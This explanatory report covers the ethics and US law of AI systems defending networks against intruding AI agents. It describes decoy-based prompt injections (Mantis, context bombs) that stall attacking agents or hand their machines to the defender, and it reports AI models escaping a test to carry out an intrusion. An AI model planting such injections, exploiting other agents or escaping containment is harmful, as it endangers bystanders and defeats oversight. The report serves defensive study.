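# Proportionality and discrimination rules for AI systems that counter other AI agents

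## When one AI system acts against another

Many organisations now use AI systems to guard their computer networks, and some of the intruders are also AI systems. Rules of proportionality and discrimination limit which targets the guarding system may act against, how much harm it may do, and how much of that harm may fall on people who had no part in the attack. The vocabulary comes from cybersecurity, law and moral philosophy, which sometimes use the same word in different senses.

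In a hypothetical case, an AI system monitoring an insurance company's network detects an AI agent copying medical claims from a storage server. The agent is sending several hundred files a second to a server that somebody has rented from a cloud company abroad. Its commands arrive through a hospital computer that an intruder took over some weeks earlier. The insurer's system could block the connection, or steer the agent into a decoy store of false records and watch what it does there. It could also break into the rented server or the hospital's computer to stop the theft at its source. The system cannot see what else the hospital's computer does, and the agent will have copied most of the files by the time a human analyst has read the alert.

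### Agents and the case for automation

Definitions of an AI agent vary. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) uses the term for a system built on a language model that can plan and act towards a goal over many steps. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed systems, uses a more practical test. An agent must reliably make at least three tool calls (requests to run another program, such as a search or a file transfer) on its own, given a general task without step-by-step instructions. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent's work as a repeating cycle of gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome. Software around the model, known as the harness, keeps the cycle going. For example, the thief in the insurer's network might list a folder, try to copy it, be refused, and try again with a different password.

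That cycle is a large part of why defenders want to automate. According to Baldoni's *Fighting AI with AI* (2026), AI changes the autonomy, speed and scale of cyber attacks. An agent adapts after a failure, so a fixed obstacle may stop it only until it finds a way round. Copies of an agent cost little, so blocking one may leave a hundred others working from different addresses. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) believes attackers with AI can already do weeks of reconnaissance in minutes, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*.

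The moral argument for automatic defence predates language-model agents. In *Active Cyber Defense*, Denning and Strawser (2017) imagine an attack meant to make a power generator explode. They argue that an automatic response that blocks the attack without needless harm is morally better than a human response that comes too late. But they say a defender should not automate a defence if doing so creates too great a risk of impermissible harm, even if a slower version would be useless. They compare this to the American air patrols that began on September 11, 2001, in which people make the decisions because lives are at stake and most alarms turn out to be harmless.

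Speed is therefore a good reason for the insurer's system to block the connection without waiting for anyone, but a poor reason for an automatic break-in at the hospital, since the block already stops the theft. A defender might also hand the hard cases to a person. *Agents of Chaos* cites a six-level scale of autonomy on which a level 3 agent, unlike a level 2 agent, can recognise that a situation exceeds its competence and pass control to a human. Passing control helps only if the harmless measure has given that person time to respond.

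### Parties and targets

The defender is the AI system together with the organisation that runs it, because only the organisation can be held responsible for what the system does. The operator is the person or organisation that deployed the intruding agent. The host is the company whose machines or model service the agent runs on. The insurer may be dealing with two hosts: the cloud company that rents out the server and the developer whose language model the agent uses. Baldoni points out that a host may have direct technical control that governments lack, and may be able to monitor, restrict or stop the agent. The insurer can ask a host to act, but it cannot count on a reply within seconds.

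The hospital owns an intermediate machine and has done nothing except fail to keep an intruder out. If the insurer shuts down the hospital's computer, the hospital becomes a bystander, meaning anyone who took no part in the attack but is harmed by a counter-action. Its patients also become bystanders, as do any other customers whose data is on the rented server.

Operators can be hard to find even when they aren't hiding, and an account name gives a defender only weak evidence of who is behind an agent. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026 and gained more than 1.5 million agent accounts within days. About 17,000 people were behind those accounts, with an average of nearly 90 agents each. Csernatoni and Pawlak argue that when so few people act through so many agents, it becomes much harder to trace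 who wrote or did something and who should be held responsible for it.

The agent itself may be hostile, hijacked or malfunctioning. A hostile agent does harm because its operator directs it to. A hijacked agent belongs to an innocent party, but an attacker has taken it over. One way to do this is prompt injection, which means placing text where the language model will read it to make the model follow new instructions. A malfunctioning agent does harm that neither its operator nor any attacker intended.

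Three different causes could produce the same traffic in the insurer's logs. A criminal group may have sent the agent to steal claims, a supplier's invoicing agent may have acted on an instruction planted in an email, or a supplier's agent preparing a legitimate report may have found a password in a shared folder and used it to fetch far more than it needed. Blocking the connection is a sensible first response to each. The next step should depend heavily on the cause, because a telephone call to the supplier might end the second and third cases but would be pointless in the first. Baldoni lists much the same possibilities as questions for investigators, who normally have days to answer them.

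An intruder controls the hospital's computer, but the hospital may have no agent of its own involved. A defender can correctly identify the intruder's agent as hostile and still harm the hospital when acting against it.

### Necessity, discrimination and proportionality

Necessity is the duty to use a harmful measure only when no less harmful one would work. A householder who can keep a stranger out by locking the door is not justified in hitting them.

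Discrimination, known in the law of armed conflict as distinction, is the duty to direct a counter-action only at legitimate targets. For example, a shop guard chasing a thief in a red coat may not tackle someone else just because they are also wearing a red coat.

Proportionality limits how much harm is allowed, even when the target is the right one and nothing gentler would work. A shopkeeper may grab the sleeve of someone stealing a chocolate bar but may not break the thief's arm, even if that is the only way to save the chocolate.

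Breaking into the rented server fails the necessity test if a block would have stopped the theft. Disabling the hospital's computer raises a problem of discrimination because its owner is also a victim of the attacker. Wiping the rented server could be disproportionate, even if it is necessary and well aimed, if forty small businesses keep their accounts on it.

Sources differ on what a proportionate response should be measured against. Denning and Strawser weigh the defensive harm against the unjust harm it prevents. In their example, a state that catches a foreign aircraft on an unauthorised reconnaissance flight in peacetime may escort it to an airfield but may not shoot it down. In law, the measure may be the injury already suffered, the threat still to be met, or the military advantage expected, depending on which body of law applies. Aspen Digital's *Understanding Offensive Cyber Action*,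 which is concerned with deterring attackers, compares the response with the attack and warns that weak responses to major attacks invite more of them. On that reading, proportionality sets a minimum response as well as a maximum. Denning and Strawser would not count harm added to reach that minimum as defence, because they class retaliation for a past attack as offence. For an automatic system, it is safer to treat proportionality only as a maximum, because a minimum would oblige the system to do harm that stopping the attack does not require.

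### Where the action takes effect

Security specialists divide defensive measures into active and passive, a distinction Denning and Strawser borrow from American air-defence doctrine. Active defence is direct action to destroy, nullify or weaken a specific threat, and passive defence is everything else that makes threats less effective. Encryption is passive, as is a firewall rule that permanently closes an unused entrance to a network. A firewall rule becomes part of an active defence when a system detects hostile traffic and rewrites the rule to stop it. In the insurer's case, the block and the decoy store are both active.

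Hack-back means entering, altering or damaging someone else's system without permission in response to an attack. Writers disagree about whether it is a form of active defence. Denning and Strawser include it. A George Washington University task force, in its 2016 report *Into the Gray Zone*, placed active defence between passive defence and offence and said the term does not mean hacking back (quoted in Lawfare's *GW Center for Cyber and Homeland Security Releases New Report*). Aspen Digital's *So You Want to Hack Back* puts hack-back on a spectrum between active defence and offence. People who favour "active defence" may therefore be recommending very different measures.

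When one AI system acts against another, it is useful to ask where the action takes effect and whether the owner of the affected system has agreed to it. Denning and Strawser make both distinctions, and Aspen Digital's division is similar.

| Where the action takes effect | Usual name | In the insurer's case |
|---|---|---|
| The defender's own system | Passive or active defence | Encrypting the claims in advance; blocking the connection; running the decoy store |
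| The system of a party that consents | Active defence | Removing the intruder's software from the hospital's computer at the hospital's request |
| Someone else's system, without consent | Hack-back, or offence | Breaking into the rented server or the hospital's computer |

An operation can have legal authority without the consent of the people whose computers it affects. In 2011 American authorities, acting under a court order, took over the servers that controlled Coreflood, a network of more than two million infected computers, and had a stop command sent to the malicious program on those computers. The owners had not agreed to this, so Denning and Strawser class the operation as noncooperative, but they do not count it as a hack-back.

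Some measures also start on one machine and take effect on another. Denning and Strawser recount how the Georgian government, after months of espionage, deliberately let a hacker infect one of its computers, where it had left an archive with a tempting title and spyware inside. The hacker downloaded the archive, and the spyware switched on the hacker's webcam. They call this a noncooperative counterstrike, even though the hacker was complicit in the infection. AI agents make such cases easier to produce, because a sentence planted in a decoy file on the insurer's server could change what an agent does next on a machine that the insurer has never touched.

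### The position in late 2026

AI agents have already broken into networks. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* (August 2026) lists an espionage campaign that a China-linked group ran through Anthropic's model Claude in 2025, a month-long Claude-assisted operation against Mexican government agencies, and an attack on Taiwan that investigators suspect was also China-linked. The intruding agent need not be hostile. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion that an agent system carried out from start to finish, and OpenAI (2026) later found that the intruders were its own models, which had escaped from a test.

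There is less evidence about AI defenders. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) reports 18 trials in which language-model agents defended a small simulated business network against an attack modelled on the DarkSide ransomware group. The agents could request only pre-approved actions. In 13 trials they blocked and contained the attack. In four the software rejected the agent's report because it did not fit the required format, and in one the agent validly chose to do nothing. This is a small test against one type of attack, and the successful responses were all network blocks. It is some evidence that a defender can be useful without any power to strike back, but it did not test how a defender with that power would behave.

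On July 7, 2026, according to The Stack's *The UK wants AI agents running “national-level” cyber ops*, the NCSC set out a plan for a "Cyber Shield" of paired agents. Some would probe British systems for weaknesses while others defended them in real time. The Record reports that the organisations that own the systems would keep control of the agents, that fully autonomous repair of weaknesses does not yet exist, and that the plan has no timetable. In September, Dave Chismon cautioned in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders cannot use AI the way attackers can. Chismon starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's remark that the problems of offence are technical and those of defence political.

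No agreed code sets out what a defender in the insurer's position may do. In 2017, Carnegie Endowment's *Private Sector Cyber Defense* described companies reluctantly turning to more assertive measures because governments could not protect them, and called for principles to limit the practice. In September 2026, writing about a White House memorandum, Baldoni could still describe the United States as only starting to define the rules. The memorandum opens some operations against foreign criminal groups to vetted companies, with written government approval for each operation. Just Security notes that the memorandum does not exclude AI agents from this work.

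For now, defenders rely on rules borrowed from existing law. Computer crime law depends largely on permission, and the US Justice Department has advised victims not to access or damage another system even if it appears to be involved in the attack. International law governs how one government may respond to another's wrongful act, so it gives a private insurer little guidance. Csernatoni and Pawlak add that security frameworks built around human adversaries and identifiable operators are already under strain.

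The ethics of self-defence applies most widely, because it covers anyone under attack. In Denning and Strawser's version, people who attack others unjustly make themselves liable to whatever defensive harm is necessary and proportionate. That includes the operator of a hostile agent but not the hospital, which attacked nobody. Denning and Strawser would still allow some unintended harm to an innocent owner's machine if the harm is minor, temporary and open to compensation, but they warn about computers that keep people alive. The insurer's system cannot determine whether the hospital's computer is one of those.

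## What a defender can do to another agent

The insurer's system can refuse the thief's connection in a fraction of a second without anyone outside the company noticing. With an internet provider's help, it might also cut off the rented server's whole address range, including every other customer in it. Measures between these two extremes differ mainly in whose property they affect and whether anyone can undo a mistake.

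| Measure | What it needs | What it touches | Reversible? | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a connection or revoking a credential | A way to tell one client from another | The defender's own system | Yes, almost at once | The agent returns under a new identity |
| Suspension by the host | The host's cooperation | The operator's account | Mostly, though interrupted work may be lost | The operator changes host or runs its own model |
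| Decoys | A convincing fake on the agent's path | The defender's own system; the agent's time | Yes, apart from the time and money spent | The agent ignores or recognises the fake |
| Injections that stall | A model that reacts to planted text | The agent's behaviour; its operator's bill | Largely, once someone restarts the agent | The model ignores the text |
| Counter-intrusion | An agent that runs what the decoy supplies | The machine the agent runs on, whoever owns it | No | A sandbox contains the intrusion |
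| Network cut-off | A provider that controls the route | Everyone who depends on that route | The connection is; the lost service isn't | The agent uses another route or needs none |

These measures are listed roughly in order of how much they affect. A decoy affects less than a suspension, but it comes later because planted instructions usually reach the agent through a decoy.

### Blocks, revoked credentials and suspended accounts

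A block can be both fast and narrow. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) set up a decoy login service on a cloud server and linked its alarm to the software guarding a store of synthetic records. When an attacking client logged in to the decoy, the software refused its next request for the records, even though it held a valid key. The refusal came within 303 milliseconds of the start of the login. A legitimate client on the same system completed all 100 of its requests. Revocations triggered by a planted key lapsed after 15 minutes, so a mistaken one would have largely corrected itself.

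The weak point of blocking is that a network address does not reliably identify an agent. Ghifiardi warns that blocking an address can affect other clients who share it. If the insurer blocks the hospital's address, it may also lock out the hospital's billing staff. A blocked agent that returns from a new address starts with no record of its past behavior.

Another of Ghifiardi's experiments bears on necessity. A small language model attacked a service that leaked its own access key, and it stole the records in all 20 sessions. After Ghifiardi closed the leak, the model stole them in none. Putting a fake key where the leak had been also reduced the thefts to none, and the software identified and cut off the attacker in 19 of those 20 sessions. The decoy therefore improved detection but prevented no more thefts than the repair did. The experiment covered only one artificial service and one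 weak model, but a defender who could have closed the leak will struggle to argue that it needed a harsher measure.

A host can stop an agent at a point the victim has no access to. Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (2026) combines honeytokens, which are fake credentials that reveal whoever tries to use them, with hooks into the running model. Together, these can detect and stop agents that exceed their assigned scope or escape a sandbox. A host can also suspend a customer's account, which is less precise. It can restore the account later, but the suspension may already have interrupted an innocent customer's agent in the middle of running payroll.

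The insurer first has to know which host to call. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built fake services that require an agent to write something, such as a change record, before they release a supposed prize. They identified the right model among 15 candidates about 90% of the time, using the name the agent gave for its model or, failing that, its writing style. Knowing the model narrows the search for a host only if few companies run it. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) expect attackers to spread the steps of an operation across several models and vendors. They also warn of attacks by open models running on private machines, where no model provider or cloud company can suspend them.

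### Decoys

A honeypot is a system with no real use, so any visit to it is suspicious. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr, 2024) recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts on public honeypots over about three months and identified eight potential AI agents.

Laboratory tests soon suggested that decoys could occupy such agents for a long time. In *Perry*, Singer, Saquib and colleagues (2025) ran an attacker built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet against an emulated company network. They tested each arrangement of decoys in ten trials. The attacker spent between 88% and 92% of its commands on the decoys, depending on the arrangement, and never extracted any data. Without decoys, it had extracted data in only two of ten trials, so the fall to zero is weak evidence that decoys prevent theft. The share of commands spent on decoys is more informative. Singer and colleagues call this an early result, and the model is now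 several generations old.

Later results depend heavily on where the decoys are and whether they change. In two exploratory sessions, Ghifiardi put decoys beside a real weakness, and the attacking model went to the weakness without touching any of them. *AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against 15 web applications, with three attempts at each. Without a defence, the attackers succeeded in 29 of the 60 pairings of model and application. Planting thirteen traps in advance did not change that total. The agents ignored traps unrelated to what they were trying at the time, and dropped others after one or two checks.

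AgentSnare generates new files, accounts and records to match whatever the agent is looking for, and keeps them consistent with what it has already shown the agent. With this defence, none of the 60 pairings ended in a real break-in, and about half of the agents' actions went to the decoy. The real application stayed reachable throughout, so its safety depended on the agents continuing to pursue the decoy instead.

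*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that removes that dependence. When a client shows signs of attacking, such as using a planted credential, the software sends everything the client does from then on to an isolated copy of the application. Claude Opus 4.8 compromised the real application in 26 of 40 tasks without the defence and in 5 with it. Roh and colleagues had designed the defence around that model and those tasks, so their later trial, which used 20 new tasks and the attack framework ARTEX, is better evidence. ARTEX, which criminals and spies had begun using within weeks of its release in July 2026, succeeded in 15 of the new tasks without the defence and in none with it.

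In about half of ARTEX's runs against the defence, its attack succeeded on the copy. This is close to an ideal counter-action, since the agent damages something that nobody needs. The remaining danger is that some requests may reach the real system before the software recognises the attacker. Mistakes would also be harder to notice than with a block, because a customer wrongly sent to the copy might fill in forms that nobody will process.

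Attackers are also learning to spot decoys. *Rouxii* (2026), by Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, describes attack agents that exploit flaws in honeypots and feed false information to whoever is watching. *Say Shibboleth*, by Pasquini and colleagues, reports that Rouxii correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt listed the telltale signs, and in 19% without the list. Recognising decoys does not always let an attacker succeed, however. When Wang and colleagues ran Rouxii against AgentSnare, it submitted evidence more cautiously but compromised none of the 15 real applications, compared with three when the applications had no defence.

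### Mantis: a decoy that answers back

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, a system that uses decoys to counterattack an attacking agent. Mantis inserts new instructions into the replies that the agent reads from its target.

Mantis has two main parts. The first is a set of decoy services, such as a file server that accepts anonymous logins and a web login page with a deliberate database flaw. The second, the injection manager, waits until the agent exploits a decoy, then composes a prompt injection and places it in the decoy's next reply, hidden from a person using an ordinary terminal or browser. Pasquini and colleagues explain that it waits because they treat the exploit as a test of intent, and because they found agents easier to redirect after some progress.

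The injection's effect depends on which mode the defender has chosen. In the stalling mode, it sends the agent into an endless fake file system. Every folder contains more folders with promising names, and the lists can run to thousands of entries. Reading them raises the operator's bill because model providers charge by the amount of text. In the counter-intrusion mode, the injection gets the agent to run a command that gives the defender control of the agent's machine. The defender could then gather intelligence, seize the machine or use it to enter the rest of the attacker's network. Pasquini and colleagues call the first mode passive and the second active, but both are active by Denning and Strawser's definition.

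The tests used three open-source attack agents. All three ran on GPT-4o and two also ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with some runs on GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The targets were three practice machines rated "very easy", and each setup ran ten times. Without Mantis, the agents captured the target in six to ten of the ten runs. With Mantis, they captured it in less than 3% of runs, and Mantis succeeded in about 95.4%. A run counted as a success for Mantis only if the attack failed and the stalling or counter-intrusion worked.

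Pasquini and colleagues chose easy machines because an agent that can quickly find the real flaw leaves little time for a decoy to distract it. The reasoning is sound, but these attackers were limited. In tests on two harder machines, the agent failed every time, even without Mantis.

Counter-intrusion was slightly more reliable than stalling because it needed only a single action by the agent to succeed, while stalling had to hold the agent for the rest of the run. Most failures involved the web page, where an agent that got the planted exploit wrong a few times would move on to the real service and never receive the injection. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can confine the agent to a sandbox, which makes counter-intrusion much less effective, or tell it to avoid known decoys.

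### Do newer models resist?

The 95% figure comes from tests on 2024 models. Two years later, *Say Shibboleth*, which has the same lead author, Pasquini, reported that developers increasingly train models and build harnesses to resist injected instructions. Its new traps are designed to work without such instructions. The thirteen planted traps that made no difference in the AgentSnare tests included prompt injections and attempts to make the agent run code. Those tests differed from the Mantis experiment because Wang and colleagues planted everything in advance instead of waiting for an exploit, but the result is still a poor sign for fixed injections.

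A model that resists most prompt injections may still be vulnerable to some. Willison (2026) discusses a test in which 6,000 injection attempts failed, but points out that a more sophisticated attacker might still succeed. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), a swarm of agents that share notes as they search for wording that works defeated even the most robust models. The paper also distinguishes resistance to injection from knowledge of security, since a model may accept an injected instruction and still refuse a step that it recognises as harmful. If so, injections that stall an attacking agent may keep working after those that make it open its own machine to the defender have stopped, because the agent is less likely to see harm in wandering through folders than in giving a stranger access.

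Another kind of planted text, the "context bomb", exploits the model's safety training. It is a short string, hidden in a decoy secret, that raises a subject the model must refuse to discuss, so the agent stops working. In Tracebit's *Context bombs*, a test of five models over 152 runs, one such string cut complete takeovers of a cloud account from 36% of runs to 1%. Claude Opus 4.8 gained full control in 93% of its runs without the string and in none with it. Tracebit sells decoys of this kind, so other groups should repeat the test before anyone relies on the figures. Schneier (2026), in *Prompt Injections for Defense*, notes that the method works only against models with guardrails and expects more attackers to run models without them.

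Tracebit has since widened the term "context bomb" to cover traps that waste an agent's effort. In *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs*, Tracebit tested nine techniques, including false leads and pointless recovery tasks, on seven models. Townsend (2026) reports in *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets* that the techniques cut attack success by up to 91% and made a successful attack 23 times as expensive.

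Wasting an attacker's money can also cost the defender money. Wang and colleagues estimate that generating decoys with a leading commercial model would cost $0.72 to $3.61 per trapped agent, or up to $485 an hour against 32 agents at once. They avoided this expense by training a small model that runs on the defender's own hardware. If the trapped agent was hijacked, its innocent owner bears the extra costs instead of the attacker.

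### Entering the agent's machine

Counter-intrusion no longer depends on prompt injection, so a model's resistance to injected text may not protect its operator. David (2026), in *ARTEX Honeypots*, describes seven decoys that the security firm NebuSec built against the agent ARTEX. In laboratory tests, six of them ran NebuSec's code inside the agent's container, an isolated compartment on its machine, in 33 of 36 runs, and the seventh did so in all eight of its runs. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026) also demonstrates counter-intrusion without injection.

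These results come from laboratory tests against particular software, and David cautions that they do not give a success rate for real attacks. David also recommends a well-known remedy, which is to run each task in a disposable sandbox with no secrets and restricted network access. If an attacker follows that advice, the defender gains control of an almost empty container. The defender's measure therefore works best against careless operators, who may include beginners and legitimate security testers as well as criminals.

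A defender who breaks into another agent's machine cannot fully undo the intrusion. Closing the connection ends the access, but the owner will not know what the defender copied or changed and may have to rebuild the machine. The owner may also be a bystander, such as a hospital. *Say Shibboleth*, by Pasquini and colleagues, lists methods for gaining such access but describes them as not generally applicable because they can count as hack-back.

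### Cutting the network

The bluntest measure is to cut the connections that the agent uses. An internet provider can discard all traffic to an address or a range of addresses, which engineers call blackholing. A cloud company can disconnect a server, and staff at a data centre can turn off its power. Each of these steps needs the cooperation of someone who controls the infrastructure, and each affects everyone who shares it. A provider can restore a route quickly, but other businesses on the same server cannot recover the working time they lost.

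Cutting an agent's link to its operator can also fail to stop an agent that is already inside the victim's network. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect AI-driven malware that works there with little or no outside contact, so a cut-off might keep stolen data from leaving but not stop the damage. The insurer can get much the same protection by disconnecting its own storage server, at its own expense. Shutting down large parts of the internet, or sending "hunter-killer" AI after an agent, is a response to a separate problem, an AI that spreads by itself.

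### Planted text hits whatever reads it

Researchers who study highly autonomous attack agents have compared hostile inputs of this kind to landmines rather than tracking missiles. The defender has to guess where an unknown agent will go and put the text in its path. The most reliable ways to write such text require the model's weights, which a network defender won't normally have. Finding general-purpose wording without the weights is possible, but it usually takes hundreds or thousands of attempts with feedback from the target, and a defender may meet the agent only briefly. The agent's operator can also filter or paraphrase incoming text before the model reads it.

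If the agent uses a model with downloadable weights, however, and the defender can identify it, the defender can rehearse on a private copy. The agent's path is also easier to guess if every intruder must go through the same narrow part of the network. Few organisations have the staff for this, so the same researchers consider planted inputs a low-odds option for advanced defenders and advise against making them the first line of defence.

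Their comparison concerns reliability, but it applies at least as strongly to discrimination. Just as a mine can harm a farmer as well as a soldier, text planted against a thief's agent can also affect a search crawler, a supplier's invoicing agent or the assistant that the insurer's own analyst uses to read the logs. Mantis hides the text from people, which protects them but not harmless agents.

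Mantis waits until an agent exploits a decoy before it launches its injection, which helps protect honest agents, but how well depends on the decoy. Few honest agents have a reason to break a login page with database commands. Logging in anonymously to a file server is much weaker evidence of an attack, because some public servers are meant to be used that way. Mantis can also hide hints in the greeting that a decoy sends to every visitor, telling language models that the service has a flaw. These hints reach agents that have exploited nothing, and could lead one of them to exploit the decoy and trigger the injection.

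Harmless agents can take bait. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but used a planted key that looked like a leak, and the system cut the agent off. In another trial, a legitimate agent saw the bait and left it alone. These were single trials with small models, so they do not show how often this would happen in practice. Ghifiardi concludes that defenders should treat use of bait as a strong signal but not proof, and respond with narrow, reversible measures.

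The harm depends on what the bait triggers. In Ghifiardi's system, a supplier's agent that uses a fake key loses access for 15 minutes. A context bomb in the same place could stop the agent from working until somebody restarts it, and a counter-intrusion would give the insurer access to the supplier's machine. A defender that cannot control which agents read its planted text should therefore choose an effect it would be willing to inflict on a harmless agent.

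## What private defenders may lawfully do outside their own networks

In the United States, a company may do very little to an intruder's agent outside its own network, though it may do a great deal inside it. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, makes no exception for victims. A bill that would have created one failed in two successive Congresses. In August 2026 the White House created a separate way for selected companies to act against foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf.

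### Why a victim may not hack back

The CFAA is section 1030 of the U.S. Code's title on *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. Its broadest offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or exceeding authorised access, and obtaining information. It is also an offence to knowingly send a program, information, code or command and thereby intentionally damage a computer without authorisation, or to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and cause damage and loss, even by accident.

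The insurer would therefore need the hospital's permission to enter the hospital's computer, even though the insurer was robbed through it. It would also need permission to enter the rented server. The statute covers foreign computers whose use affects American commerce or communications, and a computer remains protected when a criminal is using it.

A good motive is unlikely to make it lawful for a defender to enter an attacker's system without permission. In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA, ruling that using an authorised account for an improper purpose is not in itself an offence. Raghavan, Engelking and Tang (2026), in *Cyber Offense*, doubt that the ruling allows defenders such entry. Aspen Digital adds that a good purpose may not make access authorised, since a bad one does not make it unauthorised.

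The Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* also says the provisions against hacking appear to cover hack-back. Aspen Digital cites scholars with a minority view, who would read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour or extend the old common-law rule that a theft victim may take limited, non-violent steps to recover property. That rule fits stolen data badly because the insurer still has its medical claims, and deleting the thief's copy would mean entering a machine without knowing whether the thief had made another copy.

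The penalties rise with the harm. For a first offence, getting into a computer and obtaining information carries up to one year in prison, or up to five if, for example, the information is worth more than $5,000. Intentional damage carries up to ten years if it causes one of several listed harms, including $5,000 in losses and interference with a patient's treatment. If the offender knowingly or recklessly causes a death, the maximum is life.

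The hospital could also sue for compensation if the insurer's break-in caused $5,000 in losses or interfered with a patient's treatment. Under the statute, losses include the cost of investigating and restoring a system and the revenue lost while it was down. A criminal is unlikely to bring such a claim, so a defender is most likely to be sued over its mistakes.

### Decoys, beacons and court orders

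| Measure | Where it takes effect | Likely position under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks, traffic recording, decoys | The defender's network | Lawful |
| Beacon that keeps reporting after a thief takes it | The thief's machine | Probably unlawful |
| Injection that stalls or stops an agent | The agent, after it reads text on the defender's server | Unsettled |
| Injection that opens the agent's machine | The agent's machine | Probably unlawful |
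| Seizure of domains or servers | Infrastructure belonging to others | Lawful within the terms of a court order |
| Break-in at the rented server or the hospital | Someone else's machine | Unlawful without permission or government authority |

Decoys are legally safe because the intruder comes to them. Raghavan and colleagues give the example of a company that discovers fraudsters trying to trick its finance chief into sending money. The company builds a fake website, invites the fraudsters to enter their bank details, and records the traffic. It may do this because all the data it collects arrives at its own server. If it also installed tracking software on the fraudsters' computers, it could violate the CFAA and wiretapping laws.

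A beacon is a piece of code or a link, hidden in a file, that reports where somebody opens the file. Raghavan and colleagues consider it lawful while the file stays on the defender's network, but warn that it may become unlawful if it keeps reporting after a thief has copied the file elsewhere. Aspen Digital rates such beacons "likely impermissible" but acknowledges that a lawyer might defend some of them. Beacons could work well against an agent that copies several hundred files a second, because it will not inspect each one. But if a supplier's malfunctioning agent took the files, the beacons could report from the supplier's server.

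The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which was up for renewal in 2026, lets a company run defensive measures on another organisation's system if that organisation agrees in writing. The Act does not cover measures that substantially harm other people's systems or make them unusable. The insurer could therefore call the hospital, get its written consent and help to clean its computer.

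A court order can let a private defender act without the criminals' agreement. In 2013 Microsoft worked with the FBI under a civil seizure warrant to disrupt roughly 1,400 botnets (networks of infected computers). Criminals had used the software behind them to steal more than $500 million from financial institutions. In 2020 a federal court let Microsoft disable the addresses of the servers controlling Trickbot, a large malware operation, and stop its operators from buying or leasing replacements. In 2025 Microsoft seized 338 websites belonging to a service that stole passwords. In 2026 Google used court orders to take down dozens of domains belonging to IPIDEA, a network that routed traffic through other people's internet connections.

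In each of these cases the company had to show a judge its evidence before it acted. A court order also names what the company may seize, which makes a mistake easier to contain and to challenge. The insurer could not get an order in the few minutes the theft lasts. It might still get one against the rented server before the same group used the server on another victim, since the CFAA lets victims seek an injunction as well as damages.

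An AI defender may also leave its own network by mistake. Raghavan and colleagues imagine an agent with permission to test and defend a company's network. An attacker has taken over one of the network's switches, and the agent follows the connection outward and uses its approved measures on a third party's computer. The statute punishes intentional access, so the company might argue that this access was unintentional. Raghavan and colleagues do not expect the agent's autonomy to protect the company, and they think the network's operator and the software's developer could also be liable, along with the organisation that deployed the agent. Organisations that deploy such agents should therefore enforce the network boundary with something other than the agent's own judgement, such as credentials and routes that work only inside the network.

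### A prompt injection on the defender's own server

Congress wrote the CFAA decades before anyone could use planted text to change what a visiting program does. The text of such an injection is on the defender's server, where decoys are lawful, but it affects an agent that may be running elsewhere. The two separate issues under the statute are whether the defender has accessed the agent's machine and whether it has intentionally damaged a computer by sending something.

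An injection that makes the agent open its machine to the defender probably leads to unauthorised access, because the computer's owner never invited the defender in. An agent that lets the defender in by following a planted instruction has not given its owner's consent. Raghavan and colleagues similarly warn that when people enter criminal forums under invented names, their access may count as unauthorised because they obtained it by deception.

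A stalling injection is harder to classify. The insurer doesn't enter anyone else's system, and the agent keeps running as it searches an endless set of fake folders. Its operator pays for the wasted work, but that expense alone is not "damage", which the statute defines as impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. A context bomb, which provokes the model into refusing to continue, comes closer to that definition because the defender intentionally makes a program unavailable, although the model's own safety training causes the refusal. Aspen Digital cautions that, for all such measures, courts have interpreted "access" very broadly.

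The nearest analogy in Aspen Digital's analysis is a booby trap, a disguised program that activates after a thief takes it. A victim might argue in court that it neither accessed the thief's system nor knowingly sent the program there, because the thief took the program and the victim issued no commands afterwards. Aspen Digital still considers booby traps that wipe a computer's memory probably unlawful. An injection that only wastes time is more likely to be lawful because it destroys nothing.

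A defender who follows this legal argument too closely could end up planting text that affects more innocent agents. The argument works best for text left in a file for any agent to copy. It works less well for Mantis, which sends its injection only after an agent has exploited a decoy. Because Mantis chooses its targets more carefully, its operator would find it harder to deny having knowingly sent the text. A better rule would favour the defender who waits for evidence of an attack, but Congress or the courts would have to create it.

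### The Active Cyber Defense Certainty bill

In October 2017 Representatives Tom Graves and Kyrsten Sinema introduced the *Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act* (2017) in the U.S. Congress. One of its two proposed changes to the CFAA was a full exception for beacons that a thief copied from the defender's computer, as long as the beacons did not destroy data, impair the essential functions of the attacker's system or create a back door into it.

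The second change gave a victim of "persistent" intrusion a defence to criminal prosecution for entering the attacker's computer. The victim could enter only to gather information for one of three purposes: to identify the attacker for the authorities, to disrupt continuing attacks on its own network, or to watch the attacker's methods to improve its defences. The defence did not apply to civil claims, so anyone the victim harmed could still sue.

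The bill excluded several kinds of conduct:

- intentionally destroying information on someone else's computer, or making it inoperable, unless the information belonged to the victim
- recklessly causing physical injury or financial loss
- creating a threat to public health or safety
- intentionally causing a lasting and damaging loss of someone's internet connection
- affecting certain government computers, including those used for national security

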